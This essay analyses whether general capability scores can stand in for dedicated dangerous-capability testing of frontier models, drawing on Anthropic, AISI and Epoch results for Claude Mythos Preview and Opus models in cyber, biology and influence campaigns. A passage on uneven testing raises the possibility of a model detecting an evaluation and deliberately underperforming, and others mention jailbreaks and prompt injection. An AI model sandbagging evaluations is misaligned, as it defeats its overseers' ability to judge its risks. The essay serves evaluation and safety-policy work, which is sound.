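Ren and colleagues used the first component as a general score, then checked how closely various safety tests followed it. One of these was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The general score had a correlation of 0.875 with hazardous knowledge in biology, 0.811 in chemistry and 0.860 in cybersecurity. (The paper gives these figures with a minus sign, because it counts less hazardous knowledge as a better result.)

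These correlations are high, but about what one would expect from any test of ability. If the first component explains 70.8 per cent of the variance, a typical benchmark in the set correlates with it at about 0.84, the square root of 0.708. In these models, knowledge useful for weapons rose along with knowledge of medicine or mathematics. Ren and colleagues concluded that a model's potential for weaponization increases significantly as it becomes more capable overall.

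General scores also helped predict whether a model can carry out a long task, which a knowledge test doesn't show. Ruan and colleagues used results from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do on tests of AI agents, and programming ability mattered most in the prediction.

Newer evidence supports the same view. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sees cyberattack skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. Anthropic reports that it did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and thinks the model's cyber skills probably came from general improvement. If dangerous skills usually develop this way, a screen based on general performance should detect most of them.

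But the general score was a poor guide to how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safety training. In Ren and colleagues' data, more capable models were somewhat worse at resisting three kinds of jailbreak, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 between general score and vulnerability. A developer could therefore predict roughly what a new model knows about viruses but still have little idea how easily a user could get the model to share it.

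### What remains after the general factor

Later work with newer benchmarks found a weaker general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the first component explained about half the variance. The analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models.

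That figure does not show that models have become more specialised since 2024. The benchmarks behind it are more varied than the earlier ones and include computer use, video and a factory-building game. Different methods of filling in missing scores may also have affected the result.

Epoch AI tested whether any other component was real by comparing each one with the components of random data of the same shape. Only the second came close to being distinguishable from noise. This component, the "Claudiness" mentioned earlier, gave most weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

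This component could matter despite its borderline significance, because computer use is closer than video comprehension to the skills a hacker needs. A model could do unusually well on the component and be more dangerous than its general score indicates.

The post also asks why the general factor exists, and offers two explanations:

- In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything.
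- In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together only because developers work on all of them at once.

Benchmark scores look about the same whether or not the correlation between general performance and dangerous skills depends on how a developer divides its effort. If it does, the developer can trust a general screen only while that division stays roughly the same. If it suddenly spends much more on training a model to find software vulnerabilities, the old correlation will no longer hold for that model.

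Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent view, because it fits Anthropic's focus on coding. Natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* quotes Anthropic as saying that it experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities. This also supports the contingent view, since the attempt would make little sense if a single ability controlled everything. But Opus 5 acquired cyber skills without special training, which supports the single-ability view, so the truth is probably somewhere between the two.

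Epoch AI also measured how closely individual benchmarks agree. Among 17 benchmarks that shared at least five models with one another, the median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so sharing a category made little difference.

Epoch AI cautions that correlations come out higher when the data are sparse and span many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Ren and colleagues' data had a similar problem. Their chat models ranged from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, with a general score of −7.56, to Mixtral 8x22B, with 4.85. With scores that far apart, it is easy to predict that Mixtral knows more about chemistry. But Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, and a gap of 0.27 is almost no help in predicting whether it or Mixtral knows more.

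### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the best-documented case of a sudden gain in one risk-relevant domain. The main test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

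Mythos Preview's average result was about a third better, and it was the first model to complete an attack. Attacks with many steps naturally produce this difference between the two measures. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at each of 32 steps and has to stop at the first failure. At 90 per cent per step, it finishes 3 per cent of the time. At 96 per cent, it finishes 27 per cent of the time. A modest gain on short tasks can therefore greatly increase a model's chance of completing an attack.

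AISI returned to the model in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which estimates time horizons like METR's, but for cyber tasks and with an 80 per cent success rate. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

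Anthropic's own index also rose faster than before, with Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the previous trend, or about five months ahead of it. This lead can be roughly compared with the gain in cybersecurity. AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, was 16 minutes. If that model was on trend, a doubling time of 4.7 months gives about 50 minutes for a typical frontier model in May 2026, and about 100 minutes for a model five months ahead. But Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert more than eight hours.

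So the model was apparently much further ahead in cybersecurity than in general capability. This comparison is very uncertain, because Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend and six tasks is a small sample. AISI timed human experts on only some of these tasks, and the model succeeded so often that AISI could hardly measure its limit.

AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. It also noted that the simulated networks had no active defenders and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore don't show whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended company.

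In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about large language models, played down Mythos Preview's general progress. He was mainly responding to METR's graph of time horizons in software, and he objected to its success rate of only 50 per cent. He added that the model was "not actually far off trend" on Epoch's index, a broader measure, but he based this on a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam, not a score published by Epoch.

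Marcus and Anthropic disagree about the size of the jump in general performance, but their scores come from different sets of benchmarks, and Anthropic's has a wide margin of error. Marcus accepts that the model was "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors". He thinks its techniques probably work best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

Marcus's reading is more worrying for screening based on general performance. If he is right, Mythos Preview became able to take over a simulated company network while its general score was close to normal. On Anthropic's reading, the general score rose sharply along with the cyber score, so a general screen would have given some warning. Anthropic did judge Mythos Preview "significantly more capable" than Opus 4.6, so its actual screen worked in this case.

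The measured improvement also depended on the cyber test. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, Anthropic reported a rise from 0.67 for Opus 4.6 to 0.83 for Mythos Preview. The difference was larger when the models had to turn vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts and could use only one of the bugs, unreliably, while Mythos Preview could use four.

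AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished the company network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the first version. It also completed a second simulation, based on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts; the first version had never completed it. A comparison made at release can therefore soon be out of date, even if the model's name stays the same.

### Similar scores, different exploits

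Results from three later Claude models allow a more direct comparison. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in attacking 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The last of its 16 stages is a full exploit that lets an attacker run any code. Anthropic gave each model 410 attempts, five per vulnerability in each of two set-ups. In the second set-up, the software prompted a model to keep trying if it gave up early.

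| Model | Anthropic's capability index | Average stages completed, second set-up | Full exploits, both set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 10.80 | 132 |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 10.14 | 99 |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | 5.56 | 2 |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had nearly the same score on the general performance index, but Mythos 5 produced a third more full exploits. A developer that used only the index would have had no reason to expect this difference.

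Opus 5 scored 6.6 points higher on the index than Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain in effective compute might correspond to six to nine points, so a screen set at fourfold could easily have let Opus 5 through without a full assessment. Yet the number of full exploits rose from 2 to 99, or from less than 1 per cent of attempts to 24 per cent. The index scores come from two different editions, so the true gap in scores may be slightly larger or smaller.

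The general score still pointed in the right direction, since Opus 5 was better both in general and at hacking. But a small gain in general performance can come with a large gain in a dangerous skill, as it does in the middle of the S-shaped curves described earlier. A developer that sets its screen at a fixed gain in general performance needs to know how steep the curve is for the dangerous skill at that point, and it can learn this only by testing that skill.

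### Biology and automated AI research

The data on biology are more limited and show a smaller change. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card, reports a trial in which people used the model to write virology protocols. Their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, about a third fewer than the 6.6 for Opus 4.6. The model also did better than three-quarters of a group of leading American specialists at predicting what biological sequences do.

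Anthropic nevertheless found that Mythos Preview was below its threshold for novel weapons. According to *Overview*, another page of the same summary, the model lacked the open-ended scientific reasoning needed for truly new work and was poor at deciding which hypotheses to pursue. The model improved in both biology and cybersecurity, but Anthropic described only the cyber result as a "step-change". We can't say how much larger the cyber gain was, because the two have no common scale. A third fewer failures could be a minor improvement or the difference between a protocol that fails and one that works.

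Mythos Preview improved substantially at automated AI research. It rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning problem from an outside partner, while Opus 4.6 found two. Based on a simplified version of the task, the partner estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week for the same work. But the task was well defined and unusually easy to check, and the model did not judge the quality of its own ideas well. Only one of 18 Anthropic employees surveyed thought it could replace an entry-level researcher.

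On software tasks in general, Mythos Preview was probably closer to the trend than it was in cybersecurity. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80 per cent time horizon for software had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only to 4.0 months. This is weak evidence, because one model can't change a long trend much.

An individual research skill can get worse while the general score rises. Opus 5 scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's index, and it was much better at writing a compiler and speeding up the training of a language model. But it made larger errors in a forecasting task (5.68 compared with 4.78). A developer worried about AI systems that improve AI would want to know which of these skills limits progress, and an average does not show that.

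### One large error among many small ones

A correlation describes a whole group of models, so it can be high even when the prediction for one of them is badly wrong. In a hypothetical example, a developer has fully assessed model G and is now screening model H. Model H would need stronger safeguards if its cyber score reached 80.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
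| General score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 72 |
| Cyber score | 12 | 18 | 33 | 38 | 52 | 59 | 71 | 95 |

The ordinary correlation between the two scores is 0.97. The rank correlation, the type that Ren and colleagues and Epoch AI report, is 1, because every model with a higher general score also has a higher cybersecurity score. Based on the first seven models, one would expect H to score about 72 in cybersecurity, but it scores 95. The developer sees a general gain of two points and skips the full assessment, although H is well past the level that calls for stronger safeguards.

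Real correlations are lower, so moderate surprises should be fairly common. If we treat Ren and colleagues' figure of 0.86 for cybersecurity as an ordinary correlation, about 26 per cent of the variance is unexplained (1 − 0.86²). If cyber scores across all models had a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error in predicting a model's cyber score from its general score would be about 10 points.

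A screening comparison involves two such errors, one for each model. If they are independent, the typical error in predicting the gap is about 14 points (10 × √2). Suppose the new model's general score implies a six-point gain in cybersecurity. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a one in six chance that the real gain is more than 20 points. Successive models from one company probably share many strengths and weaknesses, so the true chance may be much lower.

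A researcher studying 26 models can tolerate errors like these because they mostly cancel out. A developer can't average them, because it decides on each release separately and the safety of the last ten models does nothing to reduce the harm from the eleventh. If one model in 20 has a large hidden jump in some dangerous skill, a developer that screens 12 models a year has a 46 per cent chance of encountering at least one such model that year, and it can't identify those models from their general scores.

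## How can a capability go unnoticed in a domain that was not compared?

A screening comparison can miss a dangerous skill even if nobody makes a mistake. The developer may average the skill's score with scores for skills that hardly changed, or have no test for it. Some skills appear only when testers put in more effort or give the model better tools. In May 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance its frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview. That was reasonable for weapons risks, but Opus 4.8 was better than Mythos Preview at some other tasks, including running political influence campaigns.

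### Averages that hide a jump

Suppose a developer measures gains in effective compute in three fields. Coding and general science each count for 45 per cent of the result, and virology counts for 10 per cent. A new model's gain is twofold in coding, twofold in science and 16-fold in virology. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the overall gain is the weighted geometric mean:

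2^0.45 × 2^0.45 × 16^0.10 ≈ 2.5

That is well below fourfold, so the model does not get the full assessment. With twofold gains in the other two fields, virology would have to improve 2,048-fold for the overall gain to reach fourfold. An ordinary weighted average of the same gains is 3.4, which is also too low, but with that method a 22-fold gain in virology would be enough.

How often customers use a skill has little to do with how much harm it could enable. The small weight may therefore understate the risk from virology, even if it seems sensible because few customers need virology and the developer may have only one test for it.

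Real gains can be even more uneven than this. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuning behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, improved its instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the training compute would have, but did not improve its results on many other language tests.

### Missing tests

A comparison covers only what the developer can test, and the one for Opus 4.8 was weak on chemical weapons, where Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming. Experts who had tested Mythos Preview found that its errors and sloppy reasoning would sometimes have made an attacker fail. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.8 posed no greater chemical risk than Mythos Preview because it was no more capable overall on automated biology tests or on a test of organic chemistry.

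The chemistry test includes predicting molecular structures and planning syntheses. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored almost the same on it (86.2 and 86.5 per cent). But these tasks don't show whether a model can help someone obtain restricted ingredients or turn a chemical into a weapon.

They may not measure sloppiness either. In coding, Anthropic found Opus 4.8 much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed work unreported. If it was similarly careful in chemistry, it could have been more useful to an attacker than Mythos Preview despite having the same knowledge. That is speculative, but a session with expert chemists would have been the obvious way to check.

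Anthropic knew it had not done this kind of testing and could allow for that, but a developer can't allow for a danger that nobody has thought of.

### Uneven effort

The measured gap between two models also depends on how hard the testers work with each. Suppose elicitation multiplies the new model's effective compute by *e*₁ and the reference model's by *e*₂. Then

measured gain = true gain × *e*₁ / *e*₂

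A new model may really be 12 times better than its reference. If, over several months, testers have found prompts that make the reference four times better but don't help the new model, they will measure only a threefold gain, and the new model will pass the screen.

Differences of that size are plausible. Davidson and colleagues estimated that showing a model a few solved examples improved its performance on one set of language tests as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold. They estimated that asking it to reason step by step was equivalent to a more than ninefold increase on many benchmarks. Neither technique requires retraining.

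The imbalance can arise unintentionally, because staff and customers have usually spent months learning how to get good results from the reference model, while the new model may be only a few weeks old.

Safeguards can also distort a comparison. Anthropic found that, without safeguards, Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8 per cent of the known software vulnerabilities in CyberGym, compared with 73.1 per cent for Opus 4.7. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8 reproduced 1.0 per cent and Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.1 per cent, so a tester who saw only these results would conclude that Opus 4.8 was less capable of hacking.

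A model might also deliberately underperform. The glossary of the EU's safety code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines deception to include detecting an evaluation and underperforming on it. If a new model did this more than its reference model, the developer would underestimate how much more capable the new model is. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's checks on early internal use of Opus 4.8 detected no such behaviour.

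### New tools for an old model

New tools let people do more with a model, even if its parameters stay the same. Davidson and colleagues give the example of connecting a model to robotic equipment that synthesises chemicals. They note that such improvements are often cheap, so many people other than the developer could make them.

A tool can also change the gap in performance between two models. In one test for Opus 4.8, Anthropic asked models to predict which changes to the shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, would still let the virus package its genetic material. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Opus 4.8 scored 0.798 and Mythos Preview scored 0.837. When both could use a specialised protein model, they scored 0.831 and 0.844. The tool cut the gap by two-thirds, so testing only without it would have overstated how far Opus 4.8 was behind for users who have such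 a tool.

A developer that compares models only at release will miss the effects of tools added later. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, a comparison covers one version of each model, and a model with different tools can count as a different version. So a finding about the version without a tool doesn't automatically apply to the version with it.

### Mistakes that carry over

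If the assessment of the reference model missed a skill, a new model with the same skill will look unremarkable. Suppose model A can design a dangerous toxin, but its testers asked in the wrong way and concluded that it couldn't. Model B can design it too. Even a careful comparison will find no gain, so the developer will clear B based on the mistaken assessment of A.

A capability is most likely to go unnoticed when both models come from the same training process, because they may share skills that nobody looked for. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the EU code's clause on safer models with the example of a company that trains an Opus, a Sonnet and a Haiku model at once. The company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake in the Opus assessment could then affect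 every model that relies on it.

### How Opus 4.8 compared with Mythos Preview

For weapons risks, Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8. The table shows some of these alongside tests from other parts of the system card. Higher scores mean greater capability.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| Evading DNA-synthesis screening, pathogens out of 10 | 7 | 0 |
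| Predicting how well RNA sequences work, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| Same test, top 5 per cent of sequences | −0.029 | 0.214 |
| Designing RNA sequences, best design | 10.06 | 11.22 |
| Biology data problems that human experts could not solve | 40.0% | 29.6% |
| Influence campaign to suppress voting | 73.3% | 59.5% |
| Influence campaign to polarise a country | 55.1% | 42.1% |
| Working attacks on Firefox | 8.8% | 70.8% |

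Anthropic named two weapons-related tests on which Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview, and discounted both. In the first, a model designs DNA fragments that would get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic believes the automatic grading script wrongly penalised Mythos Preview for a reasonable approach. Anthropic also doesn't rely on this test to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

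The explanation is plausible, because Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.8 on some other parts of the test. But if the script was wrong, nobody knows how many pathogens Mythos Preview could have handled. The result should then count as missing rather than as evidence that Opus 4.8 was no better. Anthropic could have corrected the script and graded both models again.

The second exception was the RNA test, in which models rank sequences by how well they are likely to work. Across all the sequences, Opus 4.8's ranking was slightly closer to the measured results. But it did no better than chance at ordering the top sequences, which Anthropic pointed out matters most because a researcher would make only the most promising ones.

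This is a good argument, and it shows that an average can also make a new model look stronger than it is. But Anthropic introduced this scoring method only for this system card, and a developer that can choose a new measure after seeing the results could explain away almost any exception. In this case, the older design score supports the same conclusion, since Mythos Preview's best sequences were better.

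Anthropic said less about the biology data problems. It acknowledged that Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on one of nine general life-science tests, tied on one and did worse on seven, but didn't explain why the one better result was harmless. The threshold for novel weapons concerns a model that can replace scarce experts, so Opus 4.8's ten-point lead on problems that experts had failed to solve deserved a comment. Luck may explain part of the lead, since Opus 4.8 was slightly behind on the problems that experts could solve.

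The clearest exception was in a test of influence campaigns, not weapons. In this test, a model runs a campaign on simulated social media platforms, and Anthropic scores it against 70 criteria. Anthropic tested versions of its models with reduced safety training, and Opus 4.8 scored about 13 points higher than Mythos Preview in both scenarios.

Its messages were hardly any better, but it recovered more effectively from obstacles such as account suspensions. Opus 4.7 had also beaten Mythos Preview in the polarisation scenario, with 46.8 per cent, so the company's most capable model overall wasn't the best of the older models at this. The exact gaps are uncertain because there were only nine simulations per scenario.

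These results did not affect the finding under Anthropic's policy, because the policy has no threshold for influence campaigns. Mowshowitz thinks it should cover persuasion. The immediate danger was limited, because the fully trained models refused the task almost from the first turn and Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 would still need substantial human direction. But the company would have been wrong about influence campaigns if it had used its general finding as a guide to every kind of misuse.

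Opus 4.8 was far behind Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, so it was not the most dangerous model Anthropic had built. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 produced a working attack on Firefox in 22 of 250 attempts, compared with 177 for Mythos Preview and 3 for Opus 4.7. But the public had no access to Mythos Preview, so the sevenfold increase over Opus 4.7 was more relevant to them.

With safeguards on, neither Opus model made any progress on the Firefox test. The case for releasing Opus 4.8 therefore depended heavily on those safeguards. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic did not seem to have tried to bypass them in these tests, and he thought the company trusted them too much.

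### Was Anthropic right to test less?

Anthropic ran new evaluations of Opus 4.8 under its policy, contrary to one critic's online claim that it had used the comparison with Mythos Preview to justify not doing so. It ran five kinds of automated biology test, placed the model on its capability index, and looked for failures in about 5,600 sessions of internal use. It skipped expert red-teaming, uplift trials and a new staff survey on AI research. The critic also objected to the lack of a new Risk Report, which Anthropic doesn't publish for every model.

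The critic is still right on the main point, that Anthropic can apply a finding about Mythos Preview to Opus 4.8 only if Opus 4.8 is no more capable in every respect that matters to that finding. The critic cited the two weapons-related exceptions as evidence that Opus 4.8 was more capable in some such respect, but did not explain what was wrong with Anthropic's reasons for discounting them. For weapons, those reasons were mostly good enough. The critic made a stronger objection, as did Mowshowitz, to the change in the threshold for novel weapons.

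Mowshowitz accepted that Opus 4.8 was unlikely to add much to weapons risks. He was still unhappy that Anthropic had skipped manual tests, because he thinks developers need regular practice at them.

Mowshowitz also warned about a form of double counting. A developer could keep a model private because it is too dangerous, then use it as the reference to show that a slightly weaker model needs no extra precautions. He did not think this had happened with Opus 4.8, because Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview acceptable apart from its cyber skills. That seems right for biology. In cybersecurity, however, being weaker than Mythos Preview was never a sufficient reason to release a model, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview over its cyber skills.

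### Less capable but more widely used

A weaker model can cause more harm than a stronger one if more people use it. Suppose a strong model does something harmful once in a million tasks and a weaker one does so once in two million. If customers give the weaker model 50 times as many tasks, it will cause 25 times as many incidents.

Unlike Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 went on general release. This brought two risks into scope that Anthropic had not covered in its assessment of Mythos Preview:

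- The model could undermine research at other companies that train frontier AI systems.
- It could undermine decisions in major governments, for example by shaping the information that officials see or by exploiting weaknesses in critical systems.

Anthropic judged that neither raised the overall risk significantly, mainly because it had found no sign that Opus 4.8 had goals that would lead it to do these things. It also expected governments to give the model limited access, and Anthropic's terms bar other companies from using Claude to develop frontier models. But it admitted that it can monitor outside use much less well than its own and has limited insight into how governments use its models.

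For these two risks, Anthropic also compared Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7, its strongest earlier model on general release. This was sensible because the two models had similar access to the outside world. Mythos Preview was the better reference for capability but would have been a poor one for comparing access.

Mowshowitz took the longer list as a sign that Anthropic's risk pathways are only examples. If so, dismissing each one does not rule out the wider danger.

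A weaker model can also behave worse. When Anthropic asked models to carry out harmful tasks on a computer, Opus 4.8 refused 81.7 per cent of the tasks and Mythos Preview refused 93.75 per cent. Opus 4.8 was also somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Mowshowitz considered the computer-use results a dealbreaker. A capability comparison would not have revealed either problem.

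### Judging every domain separately

To avoid the problem with averages, a developer could require a full assessment whenever a new model shows a gain in any risk-relevant domain. In the example above, the 16-fold gain in virology would lead to a full assessment regardless of the coding results.

The main cost is false alarms. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as its reference, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of showing a significant gain by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm rises quickly:

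| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 40 | 87% |

Results on related tests often rise and fall together, so the real figures would be somewhat lower. But a rule that allowed no increase in any score, however small, would be useless, because with 20 independent tests an equally capable model would pass only about once in a million times.

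The developer could require stronger evidence from each test, but it would then miss more real gains. Suppose a real gain in virology is 2.5 times as large as the test's standard error. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate detects it about 80 per cent of the time. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 20 tests near 5 per cent, the developer would have to lower each test's rate to 0.25 per cent. It would then detect the same gain 38 per cent of the time.

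The developer would do better to keep the 5 per cent rate and repeat any test that shows a gain. The chance of two false alarms in a row is also 0.25 per cent, but the real gain would show up both times in about 65 per cent of cases. If the model had not improved, the developer would have to repeat only one test in 20 on average. However, repeating a test doesn't help if the test is faulty, as the DNA-screening test apparently was.

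A developer could also set a different cut-off for each domain, based on how close the reference model is to being dangerous there. For example, it could keep a fourfold cut-off for cybersecurity but use a much lower one for virology. That would require a reliable scale and an estimate of the remaining margin in every domain. It would take less work to use a stricter cut-off only in domains where it was hard to show that the reference model was safe.

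### Testing both models equally hard

To correct for uneven effort, the developer has to retest the reference model with its current methods and put at least as much effort into testing the new one. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* suggests ways to make results more reliable, including larger samples, controls for confounding variables and repeated tests under different conditions. Effort is a confounding variable because it can change the measured gap even if the models stay the same.

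Running automated tests on a reference model as well may cost little. In the virus-shell test, Anthropic ran each model eight times under each of five conditions, with one GPU and a limit of 24 hours per run. Repeating this for a reference model would take at most 960 GPU-hours, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models. Trials with people are more expensive because the developer would need another group of participants to use the old model.

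A comparison can be unfair even when both models get the same material. In one version of the RNA test, both models were given earlier attempts to study, all by Mythos Preview. The conditions were equal, but building on those methods may have been easier for Mythos Preview because they were its own. Evaluators could instead look for what works best with each model, but that takes more expert time and makes it harder to show that they put equal effort into both.

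### Deadlines and random checks

A full assessment at fixed intervals doesn't depend on any comparison, so it can reveal a skill that an average has hidden, the effect of new tools, or a mistake about the reference model. Staff have to rethink the tests, though, because rerunning the old ones in the same way would probably repeat the old mistakes.

A deadline sometimes requires the developer to assess a model that has barely changed. It also leaves time for a missed capability to cause harm before the next assessment. If releases are evenly spread and assessments come every six months, a capability that the screen missed will go unnoticed for three months on average. Shortening the interval to three months, the schedule Anthropic abandoned in 2024, would halve the wait but double the number of assessments.

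The developer could also run random checks itself, like those suggested earlier for auditors. If 12 models passed the screen each year and each had a one-in-five chance of a full assessment, the developer would do two or three extra assessments a year on average. If five of the models had hidden jumps, it would have a 67 per cent chance of catching at least one.

Random checks would also give some evidence of how often the screen fails, but only slowly. If the developer fully assessed ten models that had passed and found nothing wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate was below 5 per cent, the developer would need 59 clean results in a row, which would take about 25 years.

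The more immediate benefit is that staff would have a reason to do every comparison carefully, because they would not know which ones someone was going to check. But the company would have to accept unpredictable delays to some launches. It could avoid the delays by doing the checks after release, but any dangerous model would then already be in use.

The other remedies would do little about missing tests. A random full assessment might help if it included outside experts who were free to explore, because someone who works with a model for a week may notice a skill that nobody thought to measure. Testing for more than the policy requires also helps. Anthropic knew that Opus 4.8 had become better at influence campaigns only because it had a test for them, which its policy did not require.
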